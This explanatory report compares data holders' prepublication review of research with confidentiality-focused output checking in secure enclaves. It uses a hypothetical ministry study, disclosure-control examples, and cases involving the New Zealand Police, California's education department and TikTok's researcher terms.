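# Prepublication review by data holders and researchers' freedom to publish

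## What is prepublication review, and how does it differ from checking for confidential information?

Prepublication review is a data holder's right to see a draft of research findings before the researcher publishes them. The data holder is the body that controls access to the material under study, such as a tax authority with income records, a social media company, or an AI developer whose model outsiders want to test. Many data holders also run a narrower procedure called output checking, in which staff inspect a table or chart for confidential information it might reveal. Both procedures take place between analysis and publication, and sometimes the same people carry them out. But they have different purposes, which matters most when the findings are unfavorable to the data holder.

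In a hypothetical case, a labour ministry runs a retraining scheme for people who have lost factory jobs and lets an economist study every participant's records. She finds that two years later the participants earn less than similar people who never enrolled, apparently because the course kept them out of the job market while the others were finding work. Her draft includes a table of participants by district, which shows three people in one mountain district, one of whom receives a disability pension.

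One reviewer asks the economist to merge the mountain district with the one next to it, because neighbours could probably identify the pensioner there. The change takes her ten minutes and doesn't affect her conclusion. He would have made the same request if she had found that the scheme raised earnings.

Another reviewer ignores the district and asks whether the ministry accepts that its scheme harms people, whether the comparison group is fair, and whether the paper could wait until after the budget. The comparison group may really be unfair, but her objections depend on what the draft concludes, and she works for the ministry it criticises.

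Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, draws the line in the same place in StatsChat's *What should data use agreements look like?* (2015). He thinks a data holder may reasonably check for breaches of privacy, because whether a breach has occurred can be decided objectively, regardless of whether anyone likes the conclusions. If a reviewer objects that a street name identifies somebody, the researcher can disagree and take the dispute to a mediator, an ombudsman or a court.

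Even so, claims of confidentiality can be contested. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* (Griffiths, Greci and colleagues, 2019) describes a dispute in which Britain's Department of Health withheld figures on late abortions, arguing that the counts were so small that readers could identify the women. The High Court ruled for publication. A judge could test the department's argument, but it is much harder to see how a judge would assess a complaint that a paper is unfair to the ministry.

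### Where the checking happens

Researchers usually study sensitive records in a secure enclave, a controlled computing environment where everything is checked before it leaves. British organisations mostly call it a trusted research environment. ADR UK's *Trusted research environment (TRE)* (2024) defines this as a highly secure environment that holds de-identified data and is open only to accredited researchers with accredited projects. An output is anything a researcher asks to take out of the enclave, such as a table, chart, score or transcript.

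In OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English health records, researchers view their results inside the platform and do a first disclosure check themselves. They then fill in a form explaining each file, and the request goes to two output checkers. Most checks take under 30 minutes, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025), and staff have handled most requests in fewer than seven days.

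The material doesn't have to be about people. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model, so a developer has reasons other than personal privacy to guard them. A transcript of the model's answers may identify nobody and still contain something that the developer wants to keep secret or that someone could use to cause harm.

### The Five Safes

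Many enclaves describe their controls using the Five Safes, a framework that began at the UK's Office for National Statistics in 2003. It splits the decision to give access into five questions, which Desai, Ritchie and Welpton set out in *Five Safes* (2016): whether this use of the data is appropriate (safe projects), whether the data holder can trust the researchers (safe people), whether the data themselves could identify somebody (safe data), whether the facility limits unauthorised use (safe settings), and whether the results give away anything confidential (safe outputs). Output checking addresses the last question. Each "safe" is a scale, and a data holder can relax one control if it tightens others. In *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, Green and Ritchie (2023) compare a file on the open internet, where removing detail is the only protection, with an enclave, where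 the data stay nearly intact and staff review every output by hand.

Desai and colleagues ask what should happen if a project's outputs are critical of the data owner, but they don't answer the question. They raise it under a different heading, safe projects. Under that scheme, the labour ministry should settle its worries about bad publicity before it gives the economist access to the data. Once it has approved her project, it should check her results only for confidential information. If it also asks to approve her findings, it is reopening its decision about the project after seeing the results.

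Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024), in *Setting up output checking processes*, a guide for data services, say that output checking is meant to prevent breaches of confidentiality and that researchers decide what to publish. A checker may point out a statistical error, but the researcher may ignore the advice. They report that some people nevertheless believe checkers also vouch for quality, particularly in government departments that are sensitive about results. Asking checkers to read whole papers, instead of just the statistics, makes this misunderstanding more likely.

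Some organisations have deliberately combined the two. *Output Review Process v2.0* (Testa, Postlethwaite and colleagues, 2021) describes a single procedure that does both at ICODA, an international alliance for sharing COVID-19 data. Every output goes through a disclosure review. Some then go through a "results review", meant to ensure scientific integrity and to reassure the organisations that contributed the data. A contributor can insist on a results review, and the panel that vetted the original proposal can recommend one, for reasons that include the potential for controversial results. The reviewers may include the contributor's own staff. If they want adjustments, the results are held back while the researchers make them.

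ICODA's disclosure checklist also goes beyond personal privacy by barring any output that others could use to track the performance of individual organisations. This is defensible, since organisations can also have confidential information, and Griffiths and colleagues include businesses among the subjects whose data a checker protects. But a researcher comparing hospitals would lose her main table at the disclosure stage, before anyone had asked whether the hospitals objected to it.

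### Powers and grounds

Green and colleagues advise data services to ask any data provider that wants to see results before release whether it can refuse an output or only advise. They also suggest asking whether the provider is looking for confidentiality risks, inappropriate use of the data, or "concerning findings". The answers establish how much power the provider has as a reviewer and on what grounds it may use that power.

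| Power | What the data holder may do | What the researcher still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Receive the draft, or a warning that publication is coming | The text and the timing |
| Comment | Object, correct and propose changes | Whether to accept any of it |
| Delay | Hold back publication for a period | The text |
| Redaction | Remove specified confidential details | The rest of the text |
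| Refusal | Stop publication | Whether to revise and ask again |

A review is advisory if the data holder can only receive notice of a paper and comment on it, because the researcher still decides what to publish. It is binding if the data holder can redact the paper or refuse publication. A right to strike out a conclusion that contains nothing confidential also makes the review binding, and is best understood as a right to refuse publication in part, even if the contract uses a milder word.

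Delay is harder to classify because its effect depends on its length. A thirty-day delay does the researcher little harm, but one with no end date has the effect of a refusal, and the data holder never has to defend it as one. Ramsey's *Publication*, a guide from the University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston, warns about a sponsor's right to delay publication indefinitely as well as a right to approve it.

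Five grounds cover most of what data holders ask for:

- **Confidentiality:** the draft reveals something about a person or an organisation that the data holder has a duty to protect.
- **Security:** the draft would help somebody do damage, for example by giving a working method for getting past an AI model's safeguards.
- **Factual accuracy:** the draft gets something wrong, such as the year in which the retraining scheme began.
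- **Interpretation:** the facts are right, but the data holder thinks they mean something else.
- **Reputation:** the draft makes the data holder look bad.

An outsider with the right knowledge can often check a claim on any of the first three grounds. On factual accuracy, the data holder may well know more than the researcher, who may have misread a variable that the ministry's own staff created. Researchers already debate interpretation in public, so a private right to settle it gives one side an advantage.

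Reputation also comes up in discussions of ordinary output checking. Griffiths and colleagues use the term "reputational risk" for the loss of public trust that follows if confidential data get out, and preventing the leak deals with that risk. A data holder that objects to an accurate and anonymous finding on reputational grounds is raising a different concern, because the finding reveals no confidential data.

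Each clause in the rest of this report gives a data holder a power and a ground for using it. One of Law Insider's *Pre-Publication Review Sample Clauses* gives a school district 30 days to comment on a draft that links it to any outcome. If the district does not respond, the researcher may publish. The district may also withdraw its consent to publication if it determines that the work jeopardises the privacy of students or employees. It can therefore comment on anything but refuse only on grounds of confidentiality. However, the district itself judges whether privacy is at stake, and a narrow ground limits a strong power only if somebody else can check the claim that it applies.

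Other agreements may not name any grounds. Innovations for Poverty Action's checklist for data use agreements, the contracts under which providers share data with researchers, includes "publication review", meaning whether the provider has the right to review outputs before publication. A drafter who simply answers yes has not settled what the provider may do after reading the draft, or for what reasons.

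### Peer review and a funder's review

Peer review also takes place before publication and can end in refusal. But a journal's editor picks the reviewers, who should have no stake in the result, and an author rejected by one journal can submit to another. If the ministry refused, the economist could not publish the paper anywhere. Peer reviewers also see only the version that the data holder has approved. Lumley thinks that tight restrictions on the use of data would count as a conflict of interest under the medical journal editors' rules. Authors would then have to disclose the restrictions, and editors could take them into account when considering which results a paper presented.

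A funder's review is more similar, and universities have long limited it. The University of Oregon's revised policy (2021) rejects any research sponsor's limit on the freedom to publish, including vetoes and censorship, but accepts a delay of up to 60 days so that the sponsor can comment and check that the work does not disclose its proprietary data. Harvard University likewise bars sponsors from demanding unilateral changes, though its researchers must delete a sponsor's confidential information where an earlier agreement requires it. Both universities let sponsors comment on any ground but restrict the stronger powers to narrow grounds.

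It is less certain that such rules protect researchers who depend on a data holder. Oregon's ban on vetoes refers to research sponsors, and an organization that provides data but no money may not count as one. Meta had this kind of arrangement when it partnered with outside academics to study its platforms during the 2020 US election. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), the company stressed that it had not paid them.

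### Why researchers agree to it

The academics needed Meta's cooperation more than money. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who followed the project as an independent observer, judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but described it as independent "by permission from Meta". He explains in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* that the academics could not have written those papers without the company's cooperation. A researcher who dislikes one funder's terms can try another, but the economist cannot get the ministry's records from anybody else. An outside evaluator cannot build a copy of a developer's model either, so both must accept the terms or study something else.

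Researchers may also need access again. Desai and colleagues knew of no national statistical institute that had ever pursued a criminal case against a researcher for misusing data, and they say that users take the loss of access or funding much more seriously than legal threats. Enclaves therefore have an effective penalty for protecting confidentiality, but it would work just as well against a researcher whose findings were accurate but unwelcome.

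This matters even when the data holder has no formal power over the text. Lumley points out that if the data holder has discretion over who may use the data, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it is using the implied threat of exclusion to persuade people to change their results. Suppose the economist's contract gave the ministry only a right to comment. Without anyone at the ministry asking her to, she might still write that the scheme showed "no clear benefit" where her own table shows a loss, because she is thinking of next year's application.

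## What does an output checker in a statistical enclave look for?

Output checkers use statistical disclosure control, a set of methods for finding and removing confidential details. Much of their work is counting how many people each number is based on and checking whether a reader could work out a withheld number from the others on the page.

Suppose the economist studying the ministry's retraining scheme wants to take two tables out of the enclave. One shows how many people in each district finished the course. The other compares participants' earnings with those of similar people who never enrolled.

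### From request to release

The researcher first checks the tables herself against the enclave's written rules. In Northern Ireland, researchers who use health and social care data follow the Honest Broker Service's *Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026), which require them to label each table clearly, request only the results they need and remove any count below 10. Staff investigate hidden tabs, or text coloured to match the background, as a possible breach. A researcher who deliberately tries to export hidden data faces sanctions, and their institution may face them too.

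She then submits the tables. At OpenSAFELY, the two checkers see the same files as the researcher but can't directly access the patient records behind them. Each marks every file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected, and the Bennett Institute releases nothing until both approve. In their 2024 guide for data services, Green and colleagues recommend that the second checker look only at outputs the first has passed. This saves time, but the second checker may trust the first too much.

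A checker who refuses a table should say why, so that the researcher can correct it and avoid the same mistake next time. Ritchie (2023), in *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking*, compares a refusal without reasons to a waiter who tells a customer he can't have the steak and walks away. Green and colleagues also want services to record every decision, partly in case a researcher complains. They don't ask for a record of every conversation, because a phone call often settles a problem faster than emails.

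If a researcher thinks the checker has treated her unfairly, Ritchie would send her to the checker's supervisor. If she thinks the checker has overlooked some evidence, he would pass her query to other checkers, inside or outside the organisation. Otherwise she makes the requested change and resubmits.

### One table, worked through

The enclave has a threshold of 10, so at least ten people must stand behind every count. The economist's first table has one cell below it:

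| District | People who finished the course | With the small cell hidden | With a second cell hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| River | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Hill | 20 | 20 | hidden |
| Mountain | 3 | hidden | hidden |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The checker refuses the table because of the 3. Hiding only that cell doesn't help, because any reader can subtract 46, 31 and 20 from 100 to recover it. The economist has to hide a second cell, and she chooses Hill because it is the smallest of the others. A reader can then work out only that 23 people finished the course in Hill and Mountain together. She could instead have kept the 20 and dropped the total.

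Tables with both row and column totals lose more cells. Ritchie gives an example that counts men and women by the kind of institution they attended. Only two of its six cells fall below 10, the 8 women from colleges and the 4 from vocational schools. But each row also has a total, so the men's counts of 21 and 18 must be removed too, or a reader could subtract them from the totals to find the women's counts. Ritchie doesn't generally recommend this for research, partly because researchers resent losing figures that were harmless on their own.

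He prefers merging categories. If the economist combines Hill and Mountain into one district of 23, her readers learn exactly as much as they would from the table with two hidden cells, and the merged table is easier to read. She is also likely to use the merged district in her other tables, which reduces the chance that someone could uncover a small group by comparing two of them.

Her second table covers all 120 people who enrolled, and 120 similar people who didn't:

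| | Earn less than in their old job | Earn as much or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 78 | 42 | 120 |
| Comparison group | 54 | 66 | 120 |

This table is bad news for the ministry, since 65% of participants earn less than they used to, compared with 45% of the comparison group. The checker still releases it because every cell is well above 10. The first table, which would have made the ministry look good by showing that 100 of 120 people finished the course, stays in the enclave until the researcher fixes it.

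### What else can give somebody away

A threshold of ten is cautious. A count of one may identify a person, and if the count is two, either person may be able to infer something about the other. Three is enough if nobody in the group colludes, and Ritchie says it is the only threshold with a clear statistical justification. Services that choose five or ten want a margin for error. If researchers ask whether a small count would really expose anybody, he suggests that checkers tell them it probably wouldn't, but that staff don't have time to investigate every case.

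A higher threshold also makes differencing less likely. Differencing means comparing two statistics that cover almost the same people to learn about anyone who is in only one of them. In Ritchie's example, 16 people in a village earn £49,125 on average. The researcher decides that the highest earner is distorting the result, leaves that person out, and reports an average of £32,400 for the other 15. Each average looks harmless alone, but anyone with both can work out that the missing person earned £300,000, by subtracting 15 times £32,400 (£486,000) from 16 times £49,125 (£786,000).

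No checker can rule out differencing completely, because the second table may come from a different project or may not exist yet. *Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020), a report for the EU's statistical office, says that agencies therefore have to choose a reasonable set of earlier outputs to compare with the new one, such as recent outputs by the same researcher.

Dominance is a problem with totals and averages when one or two members of a group account for most of the sum. Ritchie lists twenty values that add up to £3,225, of which the largest is £2,301 and the second largest £624. If these were the sales of twenty firms, the second-largest firm could subtract its own sales from the published total and conclude that its largest rival sold at most £2,601, which is about 13% too high. One common rule sets a minimum for that error. If the minimum is 10%, the total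 passes. Another rule limits the combined share of the largest firms. The top two have just over 90%, so the same total fails under a 90% limit. Ritchie doubts that dominance often matters in practice, since it requires extreme values and a rival who already knows a good deal.

A table can also be disclosive when all its counts are large. Alves and Ritchie, in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, describe one in which all twenty men with diabetes are overweight. Anyone who knows that a particular man is among them learns that he is overweight. This is called class disclosure, and checkers look for it wherever a table shows that everybody or nobody in a group has some characteristic. They ignore cases where the answer was already obvious. The Honest Broker Service, for instance, accepts a zero for COVID-19 vaccinations in 2018.

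### Rules and discretion

Under rules-based checking, the threshold is a fixed limit. The checker must refuse the economist's count of 3 even if everyone in the mountain district already knows who took the course. The checker also has no authority to stop a table that meets the rules but still exposes someone.

Principles-based checking treats the same threshold as a rule of thumb. Alves and Ritchie give three conditions for an exception: the output must not be disclosive, the detail must be important to the researcher, and the researcher must rarely ask for exceptions. The checker can also demand a higher count for especially sensitive data. They argue that this approach is safer as well as more flexible, because a fixed limit has to be high enough to protect people and low enough to let useful research out, while a service that grants exceptions can set its threshold for protection alone.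 Adding every special case to a fixed rule doesn't work well. In one attempt they cite, a clear 17-word rule grew to 47 words and needed a specialist to interpret it.

Many services that claim to have fixed rules make informal exceptions, sometimes based on whether staff trust the researcher. Green and colleagues warn that this can lead to unequal treatment, because nobody has specified the grounds for an exception. If a checker favoured welcome findings, this would be very hard to prove.

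Principles-based checking also leaves some room for favouritism. Alves and Ritchie think researchers should decide which details are important. But in Ritchie's later guide, the researcher gives a reason and the checker judges whether it is good enough before considering the risk of disclosure. The checker would accept a request from a journal as a reason, but not a lack of time to tidy up the results. This is a sensible way to save staff time, but a checker who would rather not see a finding published could call it unimportant.

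Ritchie would also limit the checker's discretion by having checkers assume that an output is safe unless they can describe a plausible chain of events leading to a breach. Take a graph of hourly pay by age in which one 45-year-old earns far more than the rest. If all the data came from one company, readers might recognise that person as the chief executive, but the checker can easily find out whether it did. If it didn't, and the checker finds no other plausible route to a breach, the graph can be released. If checkers instead refused release until the researcher had shown that no risk exists, she could never satisfy them, because they could always think of another "what if".

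Statistics Norway has removed the human checker from one of its services, microdata.no. Software immediately releases or withholds each result, applying the same test whatever the result shows. Alves and Ritchie report that users like it. But the service's initial threshold for tables is 1,000 observations, so the economist couldn't have used it to study 120 participants.

### How long checking takes

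The Honest Broker Service takes up to 20 working days to clear final outputs and up to five to clear conference or journal abstracts. OpenSAFELY's seven-day figure covers only the majority of requests, so it isn't directly comparable with the 20-day maximum. Twenty working days is about four weeks, less than half the 60 days that the University of Oregon lets sponsors delay a publication.

Much of the wait is due to staff numbers. DARE UK's *SOAR* describes a trial of semi-automated checking at the Office for National Statistics, whose research service supports more than 800 projects and faces consistently high demand for checks. A partly automated system can handle far more requests. LISSY, which runs researchers' code on income and wealth data held in Luxembourg, took 73,000 requests in 2018 with a small staff. Its software applies simple rules and sends only some cases to a person.

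Green and colleagues show how a service might set its response-time target. Suppose staff clear 85% of outputs in a day and another 10% in three days, while the other 5% raise new problems and take much longer. The service can promise every researcher a reply within three days, even if the last group is told only that the checker needs more time. Internally, it should aim for two days. They advise against a longer target "just in case", because response times tend to rise to whatever the service has promised.

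### What the 2024 guide recommends

Much of the guide's practical detail comes from a three-day workshop that Green and Ritchie organised in March 2024. Twenty people from 15 organisations attended, speaking for themselves rather than their employers. They went through the checking process stage by stage, recording their services' assumptions and where they had a choice.

Green and colleagues advise checkers not to review the quality of outputs unless a mistake has a real bearing on confidentiality. Not all practitioners agree. Some think that careless statistics may indicate carelessness about security, and that junior researchers benefit from the help. Others fear that researchers will take less care if they expect somebody else to catch their errors, and there is anecdotal evidence that some do. A service that wants quality checks should say so, pay for the extra work and make sure its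 staff have the skills. In their earlier report for the EU, Green and colleagues found that Britain and Hungary told researchers explicitly that checking concerned confidentiality and not quality. Most countries' materials didn't discuss it, so researchers there may not know which kind of check they are getting.

Many enclaves also claim to check scope, meaning whether an output belongs to the project that the data holder approved. A hostile data holder could use this check to dismiss an awkward result as off the subject. But the 2024 guide doubts that the check works. It reports only two cases in which outputs were out of scope, and in both the subject was obviously different from the one in the proposal. It gives the example of a project on low-paid work, where a checker could hardly object to figures on wages, training, social security, commuting or housing, especially if the researcher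 argued back.

They suspect that most deliberate breaches of scope happen because changing an approved project is slow and cumbersome, so a service worried about such breaches should look at its application process. They would still ask researchers to confirm that their outputs are within scope, because the question may make some stop and think, but they wouldn't have staff verify every answer.

The guide's advice on third parties is the most relevant to prepublication review. Data services report that a provider's wish to see results before release can seriously disrupt their work. If the provider says it is checking for confidentiality, Green and colleagues advise the service to ask where its own checks fall short. They also recommend training the checkers in any special knowledge that the provider has and the checkers lack.

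The service should then settle the provider's role before any output arrives and try to make it advisory, because it can overrule advisory objections but probably not binding ones. It should also agree a response time with the provider and hold the provider to it. The service's figures should show delays caused by the provider separately, so that researchers know who is responsible. The authors also recommend offering the provider training, because few people outside data services know how to check research outputs and untrained reviewers tend to refuse too much.

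This would help the economist if the ministry only wanted reassurance, but less if it wanted to control the findings, since it could make binding review a condition of supplying the data. The paper acknowledges that this is partly beyond a data service's control. To answer the paper's questions, the ministry would at least have to say which kind of review it wanted.

### Is the checking neutral?

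The checker treated the economist's two tables alike, and the rules on thresholds, dominance and differencing do not depend on whether a finding is welcome. They can still affect some findings more than others. If the retraining scheme had left eight people destitute, a threshold of 10 would keep that number out of her paper. It would also hide eight great successes, but researchers often want to report harm to a small group.

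Class disclosure has a similar effect on striking results. Green and colleagues point out in their EU report that if nobody in a poor district earns more than €20,000, that finding is important but also reveals something about every resident. Ritchie gives a similar example in his guide, in which no child receiving free school meals has a computer of their own. He thinks such a finding may still deserve publication, and that the checker should refer it to someone senior enough to make a policy decision. In a government enclave, that person may be closer than the checker to the officials whom the finding embarrasses.

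Checkers also have reasons to be too strict with everything. They get into trouble for releasing a disclosive table, while refusing a harmless one hurts the researcher and the public. Agencies also worry about appearances. Ritchie imagines a street survey in Cardiff that found a single non-Welsh speaker in favour of independence. Nobody could identify this person with any confidence, but a reader might think it was possible, and the agency would have to deal with the complaint. This is a reason to hide small numbers in any table, but an agency that expects more complaints about a controversial table than a dull one has a reason to be stricter with the controversial one.

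Delay can have the same result. Ritchie would let checkers deal with clear, simple outputs first, which rewards researchers who prepare their work well but also gives staff some say over who waits. A two-week wait won't matter for most papers, but it would matter to the economist if parliament were voting on the ministry's budget next week.

The risk of bias is greatest when a checker reads the whole paper. Asking for it is reasonable, because researchers often submit tables with too little explanation, and text can also reveal confidential information, for example in a remark about an unusual patient. But a paper may still omit details the checker needs, such as unweighted counts, and the checker has to search through pages of argument for the details it does include. The checker also learns what the economist concluded about the ministry, and a department that is sensitive about its record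 may react to that. Green and colleagues recommend submitting the statistics alone. From the earnings table and a note on who is in it, the checker could still see that the scheme had done badly, but would not read the economist's criticism of the ministry.

Green and colleagues found little evidence for the complaint that checkers might favour some researchers and discriminate against others, and thought better training was the remedy. However, their guide relies heavily on people who do the checking, who would be less likely to notice such bias than the researchers subjected to it. The workshop's suggestions for what services should measure include refusals, reasons for revisions and the time taken, but not whether the refused findings were unfavourable to the data holder. A service could test for such bias fairly easily by sending a sample of its refusals to checkers at another enclave,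 without saying who supplied the data or what the paper concluded.

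## What more do data holders ask for, and what is their case?

The output checker had no say in whether the economist could call the retraining scheme a failure. The New Zealand Police once reserved a say in the conclusions of research that used their data. Jarrod Gilbert, a sociologist at the University of Canterbury, made their terms public in November 2015, after he asked them for figures on crime near licensed liquor outlets in Christchurch for a government research project.

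The NZ Herald reported that researchers had to show the police a draft and, if it contained "negative results", work with them to "improve its outcomes". The police could veto the findings and blacklist anyone who broke the agreement. The NZ Herald later reported that blacklisting could cut off access for an entire university.

The duty to improve a draft applied only to unfavorable findings, and the data holder could veto a draft without giving a reason. The blacklist would have strongly deterred even a researcher willing to lose his own access, because his colleagues might have lost theirs too.

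The police had also banned Gilbert from the data because of his "association with gangs". He had spent six years researching gangs for a book. The police soon apologised for this decision about who could be trusted with the data, but they initially defended the agreement, which covered what any researcher could publish.

### The police's defence and retreat

Mark Evans, a deputy chief executive of New Zealand Police, defended its research agreement in *Police statement on academic research applications* (2015). The police had received 37 research applications in 2014, many of them for confidential information, and answering them could take a lot of staff time. They expected research to be "accurate, balanced and constructive", and reserved the right to discuss findings that misrepresented their data. They had never cut off an academic's access under the agreement.

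The agreement gave the police a right to discuss findings, which is advisory review, but it also gave them a veto. The police had never cut off anyone's access, but that is weak reassurance because the threat of doing so may have been enough to secure compliance. According to an NZ Herald editorial, Gilbert claimed that researchers had been signing and complying because they feared losing access.

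An earlier StatsChat post (2015) argued that, if the reports were true, nobody could entirely trust any analysis of New Zealand crime data that went beyond the public figures. This is a serious problem for the police too, because when a study finds that a policing tactic works, readers can't tell whether the police vetoed another study that found it didn't.

The police had already revised the veto once by the time the dispute became public. It now covered findings "that relate to NZ Police" or to privileged police information, and the police promised to consider security and any effect on their operations or prosecutions when using it. This conceded less than it might seem, because almost any study of police data relates to the police, and a promise to consider security doesn't rule out a veto for other reasons. The police also kept the duty to improve negative results and the blacklist.

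Five days after defending the agreement, Evans promised in New Zealand Police's *Police value strong academic partnerships* (2015) to remove any language that might be read as restricting academics' independence. The policy released in September 2016 had no veto, no blacklist and no duty to improve results. Gilbert called it "infinitely better" in RNZ's *Police backdown on 'sinister' data control welcomed* (2016). He cared even more about the promise to release more data promptly, because he had feared that the police would change the wording but not the culture. His own request had taken 11 months, though he thought somebody could have extracted the data in 30 minutes.

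The police still control which outside researchers get access. Researchers now apply to a panel, which typically takes two to three months, and New Zealand Police's *Research* page warns of longer waits because of a staff shortage. Decisions depend partly on the police's operational priorities. There is no sign that the panel turns down critical projects. If it did, it would do so before there was a draft to veto, which would leave very little for anyone to complain about.

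### Clauses about quality

Some data holders present their power over findings as quality control. One clause in Law Insider's *Pre-Publication Review*, found in 21 contracts and, with slight variations, in several more, lets a school district withdraw consent to publication if it decides that pupils' privacy is at risk. The milder clause described earlier did the same, but this one also lets the district refuse if it considers a statement unacceptable because of "sampling error, flaws in analysis, or misrepresentation of findings", or for other reasons.

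The clause lets the district refuse on any ground, because the district only has to consider a statement unacceptable. Any study based on a sample has sampling error, which is why researchers publish margins of error, and a determined reader can find a flaw in almost any analysis. "Misrepresentation of findings" could be a fair complaint if, say, a summary announced that a school was failing when the tables covered only 30 pupils, but the district doesn't have to show that this happened.

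ICODA, the alliance for sharing COVID-19 data, handles quality more carefully. It allows two weeks for its disclosure review and two more if an output also needs a results review. Testa and colleagues tell results reviewers to look for unexplained anomalies and, in exceptional cases, to rebuild the researcher's workspace and rerun the analysis. This is a much better test than the district's because other people can check whether a rerun gives the same answer. Reviewers must also explain any rejection clearly.

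However, the same checklist calls for "validation from the data contributor" before publication, and for warning the contributor about possible controversy. The process also doesn't limit how many rounds of changes reviewers may request. ICODA could keep the rerun and still release the results after four weeks, with any remaining objections attached.

### California's limit on testimony

The California Department of Education used its data agreements to control what researchers did in court. In 2020, families sued the state in *Cayla J. v. California*, arguing that it had mishandled remote learning during the pandemic and harmed disadvantaged pupils most. The families' lawyers wanted evidence from two Stanford professors, Thomas Dee and Sean Reardon. Both had ties to research centres that had signed agreements for state data.

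In *Demand for Assurance of Compliance* (2023), a letter to Reardon, the California Department of Education reminded him that he had agreed not to "testify, advise or consult" for any party except the department or the State Board of Education. If he helped the plaintiffs, the department might seek an injunction, end the research, deny his pending data requests and seek $50,000 from him personally. Helping them would also, it said, "adversely impact our working relationship". The department wanted his written assurance of compliance by 5 p.m. the next day, and Reardon withdrew.

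Dee went ahead. His report used public figures rather than the restricted data, as did the study that Reardon would have discussed. The clause therefore punished researchers for helping the other side, whatever data they used. The ACLU of Southern California's *Provisions in CDE Data Protection Agreement Violate Contractors' First Amendment Rights* (2023) pointed out that a researcher who had witnessed sexual harassment at the department could not volunteer to testify for the victim. The letter also argued that if the department was worried about privacy, it could simply forbid researchers to reveal personal information.

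The state's lawyer had a better argument than privacy. EdSource's *Critics pan state’s justification for threatening Stanford education professor* reports that she said researchers working with the department's data would discover unknown defects, and that the department would have less incentive to share anything if they could profit by testifying about those defects. She said they should publish papers and join the public debate instead. Any agency that must defend itself in court has reason to worry about this. But a defendant can read the other side's expert report, call its own expert and cross-examine, which is a stronger right of reply than most data holders have when a paper comes out.

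The judge compared the threats to a "sword of Damocles" (Sparks, 2023, *Lawsuit Spotlights California’s Restrictions on Researchers’ Use of Its Education Data*). The department then amended Dee's agreement and told other researchers that they could testify against it, but only from public data. The American Educational Research Association (AERA, 2023) said it knew of no other state with such a restriction.

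The California Department of Education also controls research before it begins. Its *Data Access Page for Researchers*, last reviewed in July 2026, requires a project to fit the department's research priorities and have the support of the office it is likely to affect most. Researchers must agree to work with the department "rather than independently". The department links this requirement to a federal privacy law that lets outsiders use pupils' records only for research done for the department or on its behalf. But an office that expects a bad result can decline to support the study.

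Other rules in the same state are narrower. *Restrictions on Use or Disclosure of CARPOS De-Identified Individual-Level Data*, which governs data on restraining orders, gives officials ten business days to comment on a complete draft. They check that the draft protects confidentiality and that the researcher used the data for the approved purpose.

### TikTok's advance copy

TikTok lets academics request data through a research API, an interface their software can query. UCSB DreamLab's guide *The TikTok API* says the terms require researchers to send a courtesy copy of any paper at least 30 days before publication. Other sources describe the terms as stricter. The Star's *TikTok’s rules deter researchers from crunching data on users, misinformation* (2023) reports that researchers must let the company review papers, and Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking TikTok's Data Access Illusion* lists "mandatory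 pre-publication reviews" among the standard complaints.

If the guide is right, the advance copy gives TikTok notice but no power over the text. However, researchers must not publish anything that violates TikTok's terms, so the company has 30 days to look for a violation. CSMaP's *The Problem with TikTok's New Researcher API Is Not TikTok* notes that YouTube also asks for an advance copy.

The notice is more valuable to TikTok because researchers must also periodically refresh their data and delete whatever is no longer available. Suppose a researcher finds that many election videos give the wrong polling date, and half of them later disappear. TikTok has a month to prepare its reply, while she may no longer have the videos she counted. Tech Policy Press' *TikTok's API Guidelines Are a Minefield for Researchers* argues that researchers who follow the rules cannot defend their work against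 accusations of impropriety. Deletion protects users who take a video down, but YouTube lets researchers stop refreshing when an analysis needs fixed data. Without a similar exception, a company has a large advantage in a dispute over the findings, even if it can only comment on them.

The terms described so far compare as follows:

| Data holder | Strongest power | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand Police, original terms | Refusal, with a blacklist | None required |
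| New Zealand Police, first revision | Refusal, with a blacklist | Security and operations considered, but others not excluded |
| School district | Refusal | Privacy, accuracy, interpretation and anything else |
| ICODA | Delay until reviewers are satisfied | Confidentiality and soundness of results |
| California Department of Education, 2023 | Ban on helping opponents in court | The other side's interests conflict with the department's |
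| TikTok | Notice | None stated |

### When comment is enough

Data holders are right that outsiders misread unfamiliar data. Suppose the labour ministry's records show zero earnings for anyone who becomes self-employed, because another agency keeps those figures. A former factory worker who used the course to set up as an electrician would then appear to have earned nothing. The economist could easily miss this, and so could her peer reviewers, who know statistics but have never worked with the ministry's database. Her whole finding might be an artefact of the missing earnings.

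This is a very good reason to show the ministry a draft, but not to let it stop the paper, because once somebody tells her about the zeros she can check them. If she ignored the warning, the ministry could publish it and embarrass her. A right of refusal matters only if she has heard the objection and still disagrees, and then she may be right. The NZ Herald's editorial made a similar point about the police, that data often allow several interpretations and the police have the resources and public standing to challenge one they think is wrong.

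Errors can also be hard to undo. If a paper wrongly reports that a school is failing, parents may move their children before a correction appears. It is therefore better for the district to object before publication, so a researcher should give it a fixed period to reply and consider printing the reply with the paper. But wrongly suppressing a true finding is harder to undo than publishing a false one, because other researchers can challenge or defend only findings they have seen.

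A right to comment on a draft isn't enough to protect trade secrets, because a company can't take a secret back once it is in print, and the researcher may not have recognised it as one. The company needs either a narrow right of redaction or protection built into the data. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, for example, distributes data from the market research firm Nielsen on what American shops sell. The retail chains appear under codes, and researchers may not name them. An economist can therefore publish an unflattering finding about how chains set prices without revealing which chain did what. Researchers' papers also carry a notice that the conclusions are their own and that Nielsen had no role in preparing the results.

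The hardest argument to answer is that data holders may share nothing if they have no say over what is published. A company usually has no duty to help researchers, and its lawyers can easily imagine bad publicity. Even if some research under a veto seems better than none, the veto lowers the value of the published research, as StatsChat argued, and readers who don't know about the veto will trust that research too much.

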